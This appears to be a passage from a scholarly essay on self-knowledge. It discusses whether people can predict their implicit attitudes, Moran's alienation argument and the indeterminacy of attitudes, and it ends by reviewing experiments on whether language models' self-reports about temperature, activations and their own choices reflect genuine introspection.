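3. She uses what she has noticed and concludes that she has something against old people.

She can fail at any of these steps. First, the feeling may be too faint to notice. Brian Nosek (2005) compared implicit and stated attitudes on 57 topics and found that the two agreed more closely when people had strong attitudes, meaning that they cared about the topic, thought about it often and knew it well. Hofmann and Wilson take this as evidence that strong attitudes cause more noticeable feelings. But people may also have had more chances to learn about their strong attitudes in other ways.

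Ruth may also be attending to the wrong thing. In 2008, Bertram Gawronski and Etienne LeBel asked some people to concentrate on the reasons for their attitudes and others on their feelings. Stated and implicit attitudes were almost unrelated among those who thought about reasons, but substantially related among those who thought about feelings. This fits what happened to Lucy, who thought about Schroeder's finances and lost track of her belief that they would marry.

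People seem to be especially bad at learning from their own behaviour. Hofmann and colleagues (2009) showed people videos of themselves and asked them to assess their nonverbal behaviour. These assessments were almost unrelated to the participants' implicit scores for traits such as anxiety. Strangers who watched the same videos did detect the traits, so the videos contained evidence of them. Kate may have had the same trouble with her phone calls, which she made for years before she saw any significance in them.

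Even if Ruth notices her reluctance, she may discount it. She may tell herself that she treats all her patients alike and attribute the feeling to tiredness. Or she may consider it alongside so much else, such as her fondness for her grandparents, that it hardly affects her conclusion. People's stated attitudes tend to agree better with their implicit ones when they have to answer quickly, which leaves less time for second thoughts.

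Imagination may help with the first two steps. In Schultheiss and Brunstein's study, conscious motives matched the indirectly measured desire for power only in people who had first done an imagination exercise. On Hofmann and Wilson's model, the vivid images would have produced feelings early enough for people to notice them. However, the exercise may have changed what participants consciously wanted without helping them recognise the motive behind it. For example, a person can become keen to win a game without realising that she likes power.

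On this model, even successful self-knowledge of this kind is self-interpretation, because Ruth may feel her reluctance directly but still has to work out what it means.

### Forecasting five tests

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) ran four studies to test how well American students could predict their own IAT scores. The students first rated how warmly they felt towards various groups, from 0 to 100. The researchers then briefly explained what implicit attitudes are, showed the students the pictures they would later have to sort, and asked them to predict their results on five IATs. These compared Black, Latino and Asian people with White people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. Finally, the students took the tests.

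The researchers measured accuracy by calculating a separate correlation for each student between her five forecasts and her five scores. Suppose that a student forecasts +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1, where +1 means a slight preference for White people, ordinary people or adults. Her scores are 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and −0.05. The correlation is 0.97 because her forecasts rise and fall with her scores, even though she forecast a slight preference for White over Black people and scored as having a large one.

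The average correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.20 between the warmth ratings and the scores. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described implicit attitudes as people's true attitudes or as associations picked up from their culture, or how much they explained about the test.

The students were worse at predicting how they compared with one another. When the researchers took one test at a time and correlated forecasts with scores across students, the average correlation was 0.31. The students also expected, on average, to be less biased than the average student, which is impossible. Gödderz attributes the low correlation to people not knowing what counts as a "strong" or a "mild" preference on an IAT, and says they may not want to use the harsher word about themselves. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, found some support for this explanation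 by asking people to forecast their implicit preferences among foods. (Gödderz publishes articles as Goedderz.) Individuals predicted their own patterns of preference about as well for foods as for social groups, but they were better at predicting how strong their food preferences were. For similar scores, people tended to forecast a "moderate" or "strong" preference among foods but a "mild" one among social groups.

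### Knowing oneself or knowing one's culture

A student could do well on Hahn's task without any special knowledge of her own attitudes. If she knows that Americans tend to show a stronger bias against Black people than against Asian people, she can forecast that pattern for herself and will often be right. To test this, the researchers replaced each student's forecasts with those of another student chosen at random. These predicted the students' scores less well than their own forecasts did. In one study, the researchers also asked students to forecast the average student's results. The students' forecasts for themselves still gave information about their own scores that their forecasts for the average student did not.

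Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 studies from Canada, the United States and Germany that used the same procedure. Hahn conducted or closely supervised all of them, and one of the 17 entries combines the four original studies, so this is not a fully independent test. The average correlation between a person's forecasts and her scores was 0.44, or 0.56 after a correction for measurement error. In a manuscript version of the analysis, based on 1,734 participants, Gödderz also reports how well other information predicted the scores, alone and when combined with the person's own forecasts:

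| Information used to predict a person's scores | Alone | Combined with her own forecasts | Her own forecasts in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own forecasts | 0.44 | – | – |
| Her warmth ratings | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| A random participant's forecasts | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

A stranger's forecasts thus did three-quarters as well as the person's own. Much of the accuracy in these studies probably comes from patterns that people in the same sample share, and self-knowledge contributes less than 0.44 suggests. But it does contribute, since people's own forecasts still helped predict their scores after the researchers controlled for a stranger's.

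People did not simply forecast their scores from how warmly they said they felt. Their forecasts helped predict their scores even after accounting for their warmth ratings, while the ratings added nothing to the forecasts. Forecasts were less accurate in online studies (0.27) than in the laboratory (0.47), apparently in part because people online kept their forecasts closer to their warmth ratings, which were almost unrelated to their scores in those studies.

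Other studies have extended the finding. In Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, participants predicted their own scores on five tests of gender stereotypes better than random other participants did. *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) reports accurate predictions for two other implicit measures, and *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) reports them for several measures and kinds of prediction. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to the IAT. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi (2023) found that people can also predict their implicit attitudes toward targets other than the original social groups, but questioned whether they do so by introspection.

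Their doubt is reasonable, because someone can know a lot about herself that strangers don't and a single warmth rating leaves out. She may remember where she grew up, whom she avoids on the bus, or which jokes made her laugh. Jules Holroyd thinks that people learn of their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that the students made their forecasts before taking the test, and nobody can observe behaviour that hasn't happened yet. But people often predict future behaviour from past behaviour. Once Kate has noticed her habit of ringing her aunt, she can predict that she will do it again after her mother's next story.

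A person could accurately predict her implicit attitude in at least three ways. She might detect the attitude directly, interpret a feeling she has when she sees the pictures, or reason from what she already knows and consciously thinks. Hahn's procedure can't separate these routes, because people have had years to learn about their own reactions to familiar groups.

### Attitudes that move in opposite directions

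In *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris addressed this problem by creating new attitudes in the laboratory. In eight experiments with 6,794 participants, they designed the learning so that participants' implicit evaluations shifted one way and their explicit evaluations the other.

Suppose that after such an experiment a participant says she likes a stranger, but her reaction times show that she associates him with bad things. She has no history with him and no cultural stereotype of him. She should predict a negative result if she can detect her implicit evaluation, or a feeling it produces, but should wrongly predict a positive one if she reasons from her conscious opinion of him.

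On average, people's forecasts of their implicit evaluations followed what they consciously thought. On a standardised scale, explicit evaluations shifted by 0.59 and implicit ones by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Forecasts shifted by 0.37, in the same direction as the explicit evaluations. The pattern held whether people formed an impression of someone or acquired the attitude through conditioning. It also held whether the researchers used the IAT or a priming task, which measures how a brief glimpse of something affects a person's next response.

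Individuals' forecasts still correlated with their implicit evaluations at 0.30, but nearly all of this correlation came from participants whose implicit and explicit evaluations agreed despite the manipulation. The correlation was 0.35 for these participants and only 0.06 for those whose evaluations conflicted. Someone who likes a stranger both implicitly and explicitly can forecast her implicit evaluation correctly just by consulting her explicit opinion, so the overall correlation may not reflect insight into implicit attitudes.

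The figure of 0.06 is probably somewhat too low. Implicit scores are noisy, so some participants whose evaluations agreed will have appeared to have conflicting ones. Their forecasts would have seemed wrong even if they had detected their attitudes perfectly. The average shifts are better evidence because random errors largely cancel out across thousands of people. If people had relied mainly on their implicit evaluations, the average forecast should have shifted in the same direction as those evaluations, but it shifted in the opposite direction.

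The forecasts did shift less than the explicit evaluations. Perhaps people had some sense of their implicit evaluations, and this slightly limited the shift in their forecasts. But they may just have been less sure of how they would do on an unfamiliar test than of whether they liked someone. An earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, concluded that implicit attitudes are "largely unconscious". The latest version concludes more cautiously that inference may play a central role in successful forecasts.

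### Could the feeling have been too faint?

Hofmann and Wilson's model suggests the objection that a new association may be too weak to produce a noticeable feeling, and that an attitude acquired a few minutes ago is hardly comparable to one held since childhood. Gödderz similarly thinks that people become aware of an automatic reaction only if its signal is strong enough and they pay attention to it. In these experiments, the average implicit shift was much smaller than the explicit one, and people's explicit attitudes gave them an obvious but misleading answer to the question.

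This is a good reason not to apply the results to every implicit attitude. But it doesn't restore Hahn's findings as evidence of direct access, because people also have the most other information about their older attitudes. A better test would need implicit attitudes that are strong, conflict with what people consciously think, and have no history that people could infer them from. For example, researchers could make the training longer and ask participants to concentrate on their feelings before making a forecast.

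Andreychik and Bayha (2025) report a contrary result in a conference poster, *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*. They showed some of their 204 participants a new stimulus 30 times, too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, and did not show it to the rest. Only the participants who were shown the stimulus accurately predicted their implicit evaluations of it. They could not have reasoned from having seen it before, since they didn't know that they had.

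But repeated exposure often makes people consciously like something more, even when they can't remember encountering it. If that happened here, participants could have noticed that they liked the stimulus and used that to predict their implicit evaluation. Unlike Kurdi and colleagues, Andreychik and Bayha did not make implicit and explicit evaluations conflict, so their result fits both explanations. It may still show that people can learn from a feeling whose cause they don't know, as Hofmann and Wilson expect. An experiment that combined many subliminal exposures with contrary conscious information would be more informative.

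So far, the evidence suggests that people can often predict their implicit attitudes when these fit what they consciously think or can find out, and are much worse at it when the two conflict. Kate's distrust is an example of such a conflict. Before therapy, she could base a prediction only on her affection for her mother, so she would probably have predicted a favourable score on an IAT about her.

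### Awareness that seems indirect

In *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, Berger draws on Rosenthal's distinction between awareness that seems direct to the person, which Berger calls *subjectively unmediated*, and awareness that seems to come from inference or observation, which he calls *subjectively mediated*. He thinks that concluding from Hahn's results that people are aware of their implicit attitudes in the same way as any others would overlook this distinction. His belief that his father lives on Main Street simply comes to mind when someone asks, whereas Kate is aware of her distrust much as a patient who sees that her skin is yellow may be aware that something is wrong with her liver.

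Berger proposes that an attitude is explicit only if the person has, or is disposed to have, unmediated awareness of it. It is implicit only if she is unaware of it or has only mediated awareness of it. Awareness counts as unmediated if it seems so to the person, so the proposal is compatible with Carruthers's theory that people interpret themselves without noticing. Harry's opinion of plaid ties would be explicit even if he knew it through a fast inference he didn't notice, whereas Kate's distrust would be implicit.

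Berger's main argument is that people are often surprised by their IAT results. Mahzarin Banaji, who helped to develop the research, has said that when she first took the test she thought something was wrong with it, and only then realised that her result reflected something about her own mind. He thinks that if people had unmediated awareness of their biases, we would have to accuse those who report surprise of insincerity.

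Another possibility is that people can notice their biases without inference but usually don't attend to them. In experiments described in Gödderz's dissertation, Goedderz and Hahn found that people were surprised by feedback about racial bias until they paid attention to their biased reactions. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that people who had predicted their responses to pictures of minority groups were afterwards more willing to acknowledge being biased. Hahn and Goedderz argue in *Trait-unconsciousness, State-unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluations* that a person may be unconscious of such attitudes at a particular moment, but that the attitudes are not permanently inaccessible. Surprise therefore shows that people weren't aware of their attitudes beforehand, but not how they would become aware of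 them.

Berger also appeals to confabulation. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) found that men with implicit biases against women tended to choose a male job candidate and then adjust their idea of the necessary qualifications to fit him. Those who considered themselves more objective showed more bias. Berger argues that if they had unmediated awareness of the attitude behind their choice, they would have mentioned it. But they may have known how they felt about women and not realised that this affected their decision, just as people can know which stockings they prefer without knowing why. Berger accepts that people are often unaware of the effects of their explicit attitudes.

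Berger has a more convincing reply to Hahn. The request for a forecast may have prompted the students to reason from their past behaviour, or from what they had heard about implicit bias. To beat the average-student forecast, a student would only need to reason from what she knew about herself. Or she may have felt something as she looked at the pictures and inferred her attitude from that. In another study, people reported "gut reactions" to gay people that were more negative than what they called their "actual feelings", and these gut reactions matched their implicit attitudes well. Berger would say that the students had unmediated awareness of a gut reaction, which is an explicit emotional response, and only mediated awareness of the implicit attitude behind it.

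This depends on treating the reaction and the attitude as different things. If an implicit attitude towards a group is just a tendency to feel uneasy around its members, then someone who notices her unease is already aware of the attitude at work, though not of how general it is. Berger also defines implicit attitudes by the kind of awareness we have of them, so an attitude that someone came to know without any apparent inference would no longer count as implicit. Experiments can still show whether that ever happens with the attitudes that the IAT measures.

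Berger suggests asking participants how they arrived at their forecasts, and expects them to mention things such as having behaved badly around certain groups. Their answers would be useful, but might not show how they actually made the forecasts. A student might suddenly become aware of her bias as she looked at the pictures, without noticing any reasoning, and think of her past behaviour only when an experimenter asked how she knew.

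## Whether self-interpretation gives real self-knowledge

A person who correctly forecasts her implicit attitude by thinking about her past behaviour has learned something true about herself, but some philosophers think she still lacks something important. Suppose Helen's therapist points out that she is always late to meet her brother, forgets his birthday and tells unflattering stories about him. Helen goes over the evidence and concludes, correctly, that she resents him. But when she thinks about her brother, she can't find anything he has done to deserve her resentment.

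Helen has gained a good deal. She can predict that she will want to leave her brother's party early, she can apologise for the stories, and she can ask herself when all this started. But if someone asks whether he has wronged her, she still says no.

### The alienation argument

In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) distinguishes two modes of self-knowledge, which he calls *avowal* and *attribution*. Someone avows an attitude when she answers a question about it by considering what the attitude is about. Helen would avow her resentment if she thought about how her brother had behaved, concluded that he had treated her badly, and said "I resent him" for that reason. She can use the same words now, but only to attribute resentment to herself, as her therapist attributes it to her.

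Moran argues that inference alone can't give her more than this. Lynch (2021), in *Being self-deceived about one's own mental state*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If Helen learns that a stranger resents his sister, this gives her no reason to think that the sister did anything wrong.
2. Her evidence about herself is of the same kind. Her lateness shows that she resents her brother, not that he deserves it.
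3. So discovering her own resentment in this way gives her no more reason to share it than she has to share the stranger's.

The argument also covers beliefs, fears, desires and love. For example, evidence that someone, even oneself, is afraid of a dog need not be evidence that the dog is dangerous. Moran therefore thinks that a person who knows her attitude only by inference is *alienated* from it. According to *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*, he regards being unable to avow one's own state of mind as an ethically damaging defect.

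Helen might lack any of three things. The first is *knowledge*, but the argument doesn't show that she lacks it. Her belief is true, she has good evidence for it, and Moran himself counts attribution as a mode of self-knowledge.

Another is *authority*, meaning that other people have reason to take her word. Moran says, in a passage from his book quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), that a person can declare her belief with an authority that no observer's description of her has. Helen lacks this authority about her resentment. A friend could reasonably reply, "You don't resent him, you're late for everyone." If Helen had said that her brother treated her badly, the friend might have disagreed about the brother, but would hardly have doubted that she believed it.

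Helen also lacks *endorsement*, because she doesn't think her brother deserves her resentment. But if he has done nothing wrong, she is right not to endorse it. Her problem is that her resentment doesn't respond to what she thinks of him, and it didn't before she entered therapy either. A mechanism that detected the resentment directly would leave her in the same position. Moran could accept this, since he also rejects theories on which a person merely observes her own mind from the inside. But it means inference isn't what alienates Helen from her resentment.

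### Inference and endorsement

Lynch reports that Cassam dismisses the alienation argument, arguing that a person can know of a belief by inference and also endorse it. Kate, for example, could infer that she distrusts her mother, then consider that her aunt has corrected her mother's stories for years and decide that her distrust is justified.

Lynch thinks this misses Moran's point. Kate could also infer that her aunt distrusts her mother and then agree with her aunt. In both cases the agreement comes from considering the mother's record, not from discovering who distrusts her. The connection between Kate's self-knowledge and her endorsement is therefore accidental. That seems correct, but the conclusion is modest, because Kate can still know her attitude and have good reasons for it even if she first had to infer it and then endorse it.

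Cassam also denies that inference is an unusual source of self-knowledge. He suggests that people infer even the feelings and images from which they work out their desires. If he is right, people ordinarily speak for attitudes that they know by inference, so inference can't be alienating in itself. Moran would reject the premise, but Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, argues that Moran's account looks inadequate for beliefs that people did not form by deliberating. For example, Harry may never have weighed the case against plaid ties, yet nobody would call him alienated from his opinion of them.

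### Anna Karenina's mistake

Lynch gives a different argument that ordinary self-knowledge is sometimes inferential. It starts from the fact that people deceive themselves about their own attitudes. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina sincerely believes that she is displeased with Vronsky for pursuing her, although she feels delight whenever they meet. When he isn't at a party where she expected to see him, she realises from her disappointment that his pursuit has become the whole interest of her life.

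People usually deceive themselves by ignoring evidence, explaining it away or looking only for the kind they want. But if Anna could know her feelings without evidence, it is hard to see how mishandling evidence could mislead her about them. Mathieu Doucet answers that people deceive themselves in this way only about unconscious states. His example is a man who eagerly accepts his therapist's suggestion that he believes he is unworthy of success, because he would rather believe this than believe that he lacks talent. Lynch replies that Anna's love is not unconscious in this sense, since she feels it and merely misinterprets what she feels.

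A defender of direct access could say that Anna could have known her love directly but accepted a more comfortable interpretation instead. People sometimes reason themselves out of things they can plainly see. So her mistake shows that she relied on interpretation, but it doesn't show that interpretation was her only way of knowing.

Even if Lynch is right about Anna, he has to explain why she isn't alienated from her love. He thinks whether a person is alienated depends on the kind of evidence she uses. When Lawlor's Katherine lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, she is thinking about what having another child would be like and finding it appealing. She notices this and concludes that she wants another child. She has made an inference, but her evidence includes something that makes another child seem worth having. Overhearing herself say "I want another" wouldn't give her that kind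 of evidence, because she could hear the words without thinking about a child.

Wolfgang Barz would object that a person who notices her own thoughts is looking inward, so this can't be a case of transparency. Lynch answers that people can think about something in the world and also notice that they are thinking about it. This seems right, but a person who does both may still not endorse her attitude. When Nick imagines spilling salt, his foreboding is about the salt and presents the spill as dangerous, but he still thinks the danger is imaginary. Evidence that directs a person's attention to the object of her attitude may show her how things look from within that attitude without persuading her that they are that way.

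Lynch also denies that inferred self-knowledge must be indirect. Lawlor and Carruthers think of feelings and inner speech as effects of an attitude, and think people infer the attitude from them. Lynch suggests that some feelings are instead parts of the attitude. If a dog is standing behind a wall with only its tail showing, a passer-by infers that there is a dog, but the tail she sees is part of the dog, not an effect of it. Similarly, when Romeo misses Juliet, his feeling is part of his love for her. He has to infer the rest, such as how jealous he would be if she chose someone else.

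Lynch claims that one advantage of this view is that it allows for inference without alienation. That gives us a reason to hope the view is true, but it isn't evidence for it. Romeo can also be wrong about which whole the part belongs to, since people miss those they depend on as well as those they love. And if an attitude consists partly in tendencies to behave in certain ways, Helen's lateness may be as much a part of her resentment as a feeling would be. Her therapist can observe the lateness too, so direct awareness of a part of her resentment doesn't give Helen any special relation to the whole.

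Lynch writes mainly about love and desire, and about cases where the person already has the relevant feelings. He doesn't offer his account as an explanation of unconscious states. The account helps with Katherine and Anna, but someone who learns of her own resentment only from her conduct remains alienated from it in Moran's sense.

### Helen and her therapist

Helen has evidence that her therapist lacks. She may feel a flash of irritation when her brother's name appears on her phone, or hear herself think "typical" when he cancels. But she also has more reason to avoid the truth. Lynch describes several ways in which people mistreat this kind of evidence:

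- They remember selectively. Helen might recall the holidays on which she and her brother got on well.
- They attribute a feeling to the wrong state, as Anna may have done if she took her love for friendship.
- They choose a convenient standard. No sharp line separates irritation from resentment, so Helen can put the line just beyond whatever she feels.

Some observers have a motive to make these mistakes, though others may not. Lynch imagines a wife who has fallen out of love with her husband. Neither wants to believe it, so the husband may deceive himself about her feelings as thoroughly as she does.

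Who is better placed probably depends on the attitude. A person should have the advantage with attitudes that show mainly in her private feelings, and an impartial observer should have it with attitudes she badly wants to have or to lack. This doesn't settle whether to believe Helen or her therapist, because resentment is partly a matter of private feelings and is also unflattering. But if each has evidence the other lacks, Helen will probably judge more accurately by telling her therapist what she feels and listening to what her therapist has noticed.

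### Is there something definite to find?

So far we have assumed that Helen resented her brother before anyone said so. In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) deny that there is always such a definite attitude. They use the word *Worldview* for all of a person's unconscious psychological dispositions. When we say that someone believes or wants something, we offer a simplified model of these dispositions, much as a physicist might treat a planet as if its mass were evenly distributed. The planet is real, but nothing has exactly the properties the model describes.

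*Mental fact and mental fiction* gives the example of Maja, a doctor whose friends Sofia and Ali are about to emigrate. Ali thinks Maja wants to stay, though much about her life dissatisfies her. Sofia thinks Maja wants to leave but is too anxious to uproot her family. When they ask her, Maja thinks about the state of the country's hospitals. She remembers feeling slightly envious when she heard her friends' news, and realises that she has been looking at foreign job advertisements, which she had put down to curiosity. She concludes that she wants to live abroad.

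Before Maja considered the question, some of her dispositions fitted wanting to leave and others fitted wanting to stay, and both her friends could explain much of what she did. A realist about desires would say that at most one friend was right all along, but Crane and Farkas disagree. Schwitzgebel would probably say she was in between, so it would be wrong either to say that she wanted to leave or to deny it. Crane and Farkas think people can still usefully ascribe the desire to her, provided the rest of their account is complex enough to fit.

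On their view, Maja's reflection also changes what she is reflecting on. Some considerations come to matter more to her, and she will remember having said that she wants to leave, so there is no sharp line between discovering what she wants and making up her mind. They don't think every case is like this. Maja definitely believes that her name is Maja, and she may deceive herself if she says she wants to leave only because she admires Sofia.

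Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, discusses Daniel Dennett's example of Sam, an art critic who buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. It isn't clear whether Sam believes they are good or is just being loyal. Crane adds that Sam declines a chance to nominate his son anonymously for an important prize. Perhaps he doesn't believe in his son's talent, or perhaps he does but has scruples about favouring him. Crane thinks there may be no correct yes-or-no answer, because there are too many psychological facts about Sam for one sentence to capture.

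In *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, Majeed points out that a realist can reply that one definite belief might be causing Sam's behaviour, even if several descriptions fit his dispositions equally well. On Nichols and Stich's theory, for example, his Belief Box either contains "my son is a great artist" or it doesn't. Majeed argues that Crane can rule this out only by assuming that having a belief is just being described as having it by the best interpretation, an assumption realists can reject.

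Majeed also questions whether conscious thoughts are as definite as Crane supposes. Crane thinks they are definite because putting a belief into words makes it more precise, but people may not do all their conscious thinking in words. Majeed concludes that if unconscious beliefs are indeterminate, conscious thoughts probably are too. If so, Maja's conclusion may leave more undecided than it seems to. Donayre Pimentel (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, largely agrees with Crane and Farkas but warns against expecting interpretation to resolve every conflict. In complicated cases, a person may describe herself more accurately by admitting that she is uncertain and divided.

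An experiment could help show how definite a particular attitude was. Researchers could find many people in Maja's position and, before asking what they want, record signs such as which job advertisements they read and how they react to news of friends moving. They could then encourage a random half to interpret themselves as wanting to leave and the other half as wanting to stay. If the earlier signs agreed with one another and predicted what people later did, whichever interpretation they had adopted, that would suggest the attitude was already definite before they interpreted it. If the signs conflicted and people's behaviour followed the interpretation, that would favour Crane and Farkas's view.

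Neither result would be conclusive. A persuasive interpretation might replace a desire that was already definite, and poor measures can disagree about a definite state. The weak correlations between implicit measures and behaviour are hard to interpret for the same reason. Looking inside the brain might not help either. Dennett imagines discovering that Sam's last judgment on his deathbed was that he had fathered a great artist, and notes that Sam might still have been deceiving himself.

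### Making it true

A self-ascription can also come true because the person acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to Victoria McGeer, who calls self-ascriptions *commissive* because they commit the speaker to behaving in ways that fit. If Maja tells her friends that she wants to live abroad, they will expect her to look into jobs and schools, and she owes them some explanation if she never does. McGeer says people can be excellent predictors of their own behaviour "because we have the power to make these 'predictions' come true." Unlike Moran's theory, McGeer's account doesn't depend on a special kind of rational agency. The obligation is an ordinary practical one, like having to turn up after saying you will.

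Coliva makes a related claim about commitments. She thinks that when someone deliberates and judges "I intend to do it", the judgment can help form the intention rather than track one the person already had. On this view, a self-ascription can help make itself true at once, whereas Maja may need months to live up to hers.

Both effects can make people look better at detecting their attitudes than they are. Suppose that researchers ask 100 people whether they want to move abroad or stay, and later check what they did. Everyone answers by secretly tossing a coin, so the answers contain no information about what they wanted beforehand. Suppose also that 60 of them then act on what they said, while the other 40 do what they would have done anyway. By chance, about half of those 40 will match their answers. The proportion of answers that agree with later behaviour is

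$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

These people would appear to be 80 percent accurate without having detected anything. Researchers could expose the mistake by comparing people's answers with signs recorded before anyone asked them, since only about half would match. They could also ask people to predict something they can't easily control. Hahn's forecasting studies are better in this respect, because it is harder to produce a particular pattern of reaction times than to start applying for jobs.

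McGeer's point applies less well to attitudes that people don't want to have. After Helen concludes that she resents her brother, she is unlikely to feel bound to act resentfully. She is more likely to arrive on time and remember his birthday. Someone who judged her only by this later behaviour might think her conclusion was mistaken, even though she changed her behaviour because she had correctly recognised her resentment.

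## Whether language models' reports about themselves can be trusted

Helen's friends can check what she says about her brother only against what she does. Researchers can also examine and change a language model's internal states, so they can test whether its report about a state depends on that state. These tests don't settle whether such states are mental, or whether anything about them is conscious.

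A language model reads text as a series of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It does this in stages called *layers*. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and they carry information about the text, such as its language or subject, from one layer to the next. Developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many descriptions of people's thoughts and feelings. A model can learn from these to produce similar descriptions of itself, even if nothing in its activations corresponds to them.

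In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps and said that in the last it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. Some of the other steps are harder to dismiss, since "thinking about" elephants might loosely describe some of its activations. But Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini was most likely imitating what human writers say. The shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings also gave the kind of explanation an outsider would have given, and language models are trained on many such explanations.

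### Inferring a setting from one's own words

Comșa and Shanahan's other example involves a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the probability that it picks this token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only three words could come next, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the model picks the first word 98 percent of the time. At 1.5 it picks that word only 71 percent of the time, so its sentences are less predictable. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature for each conversation, so the model can't have learned it in training, and it has no direct way to look it up.

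When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and consider what the sentence suggested about its temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

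Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer. The definition doesn't require direct access, and they point out that it fits theories like Carruthers's, on which people understand themselves much as they understand others.

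Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and has the sort of cause the definition requires, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if its way of getting information about its internal states is more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

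The model's judgment of its elephant sentence fails this test if another model can judge the sentence equally well. The other model reads the same words and does about the same amount of computation, so the first has no advantage. A model would pass if it could read its temperature from its own internal workings, while an outsider needed a probe that took far more computation to find it. The model wouldn't have to be perfectly reliable, only more reliable than an outsider that used no more computation.

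Song and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Google at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. They asked the models for sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and sometimes specified that a sentence should be "factual" or "crazy". The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models that wrote the sentences were no better at judging the temperature than other models given the same sentences, and none did better than guessing.

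Comșa and Shanahan aimed to clarify a concept, not to measure performance, and they acknowledged that the model's judgments were not always accurate. But Song and colleagues' experiment shows how easily an inferred report can go wrong. A model that judges its temperature from the style of a sentence will be misled whenever something else affects the style.

When a model answers questions about its activations, it can be hard to tell whether it is relying on inference. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels based on the model's activations when it had read that sentence earlier. The model then predicted the labels of new sentences much better than chance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that it was using the meaning of the sentences, since some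 of the labels largely matched whether a sentence described something unethical. When they based the labels on a pattern of activations unrelated to that distinction, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well as the model.

They found the same problem in a study of conflicting information. A prompt might suggest that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris, and the model had to predict which of three groups its activations fell into. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, was right 46 percent of the time on one version of the task and 54 percent on another. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later activations, scored 50 and 55 percent. The model may still have used its activations, but its accuracy is not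 evidence that it did.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models recognise their own ignorance. In a text-based game, characters enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. The player must decide whether to tell a teammate something, ask for information or pass. Without reasoning in writing first, the most recent of the 28 models noticed what a teammate didn't know about as well as human players did, but none did notably better than chance at noticing that their own information might be out of date. When they could reason in writing first, several matched the human players at noticing their own ignorance as well.

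This seems to count against the idea that understanding oneself and understanding others rely on the same ability. However, the player's ignorance follows from the story, because a player who has left the room can't see what happens there. A model can infer this without any access to its activations, as the models that reasoned in writing presumably did. The others failed to make an inference about themselves that they could make about a teammate, which is surprising but provides little evidence about direct access.

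### Predicting and explaining one's own choices

People can often say what they would do without first watching themselves do it. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether language models can do the same. They asked models to predict properties of answers they would give, such as the third letter of their response to a certain question. They also trained a second model on examples of the first model's behaviour and asked it to predict the same properties of the first model's answers. If the first model had no special access to itself, the second should have done at least as well. They found that the first model did better in experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, but that the models failed at more complex tasks and at tasks unlike those in their training.

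This is better evidence of privileged access than the elephant sentences, because the outsider had been trained on the behavior of the model it was predicting. But Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. These differences could let a model predict its own answers better than another model's without introspecting.

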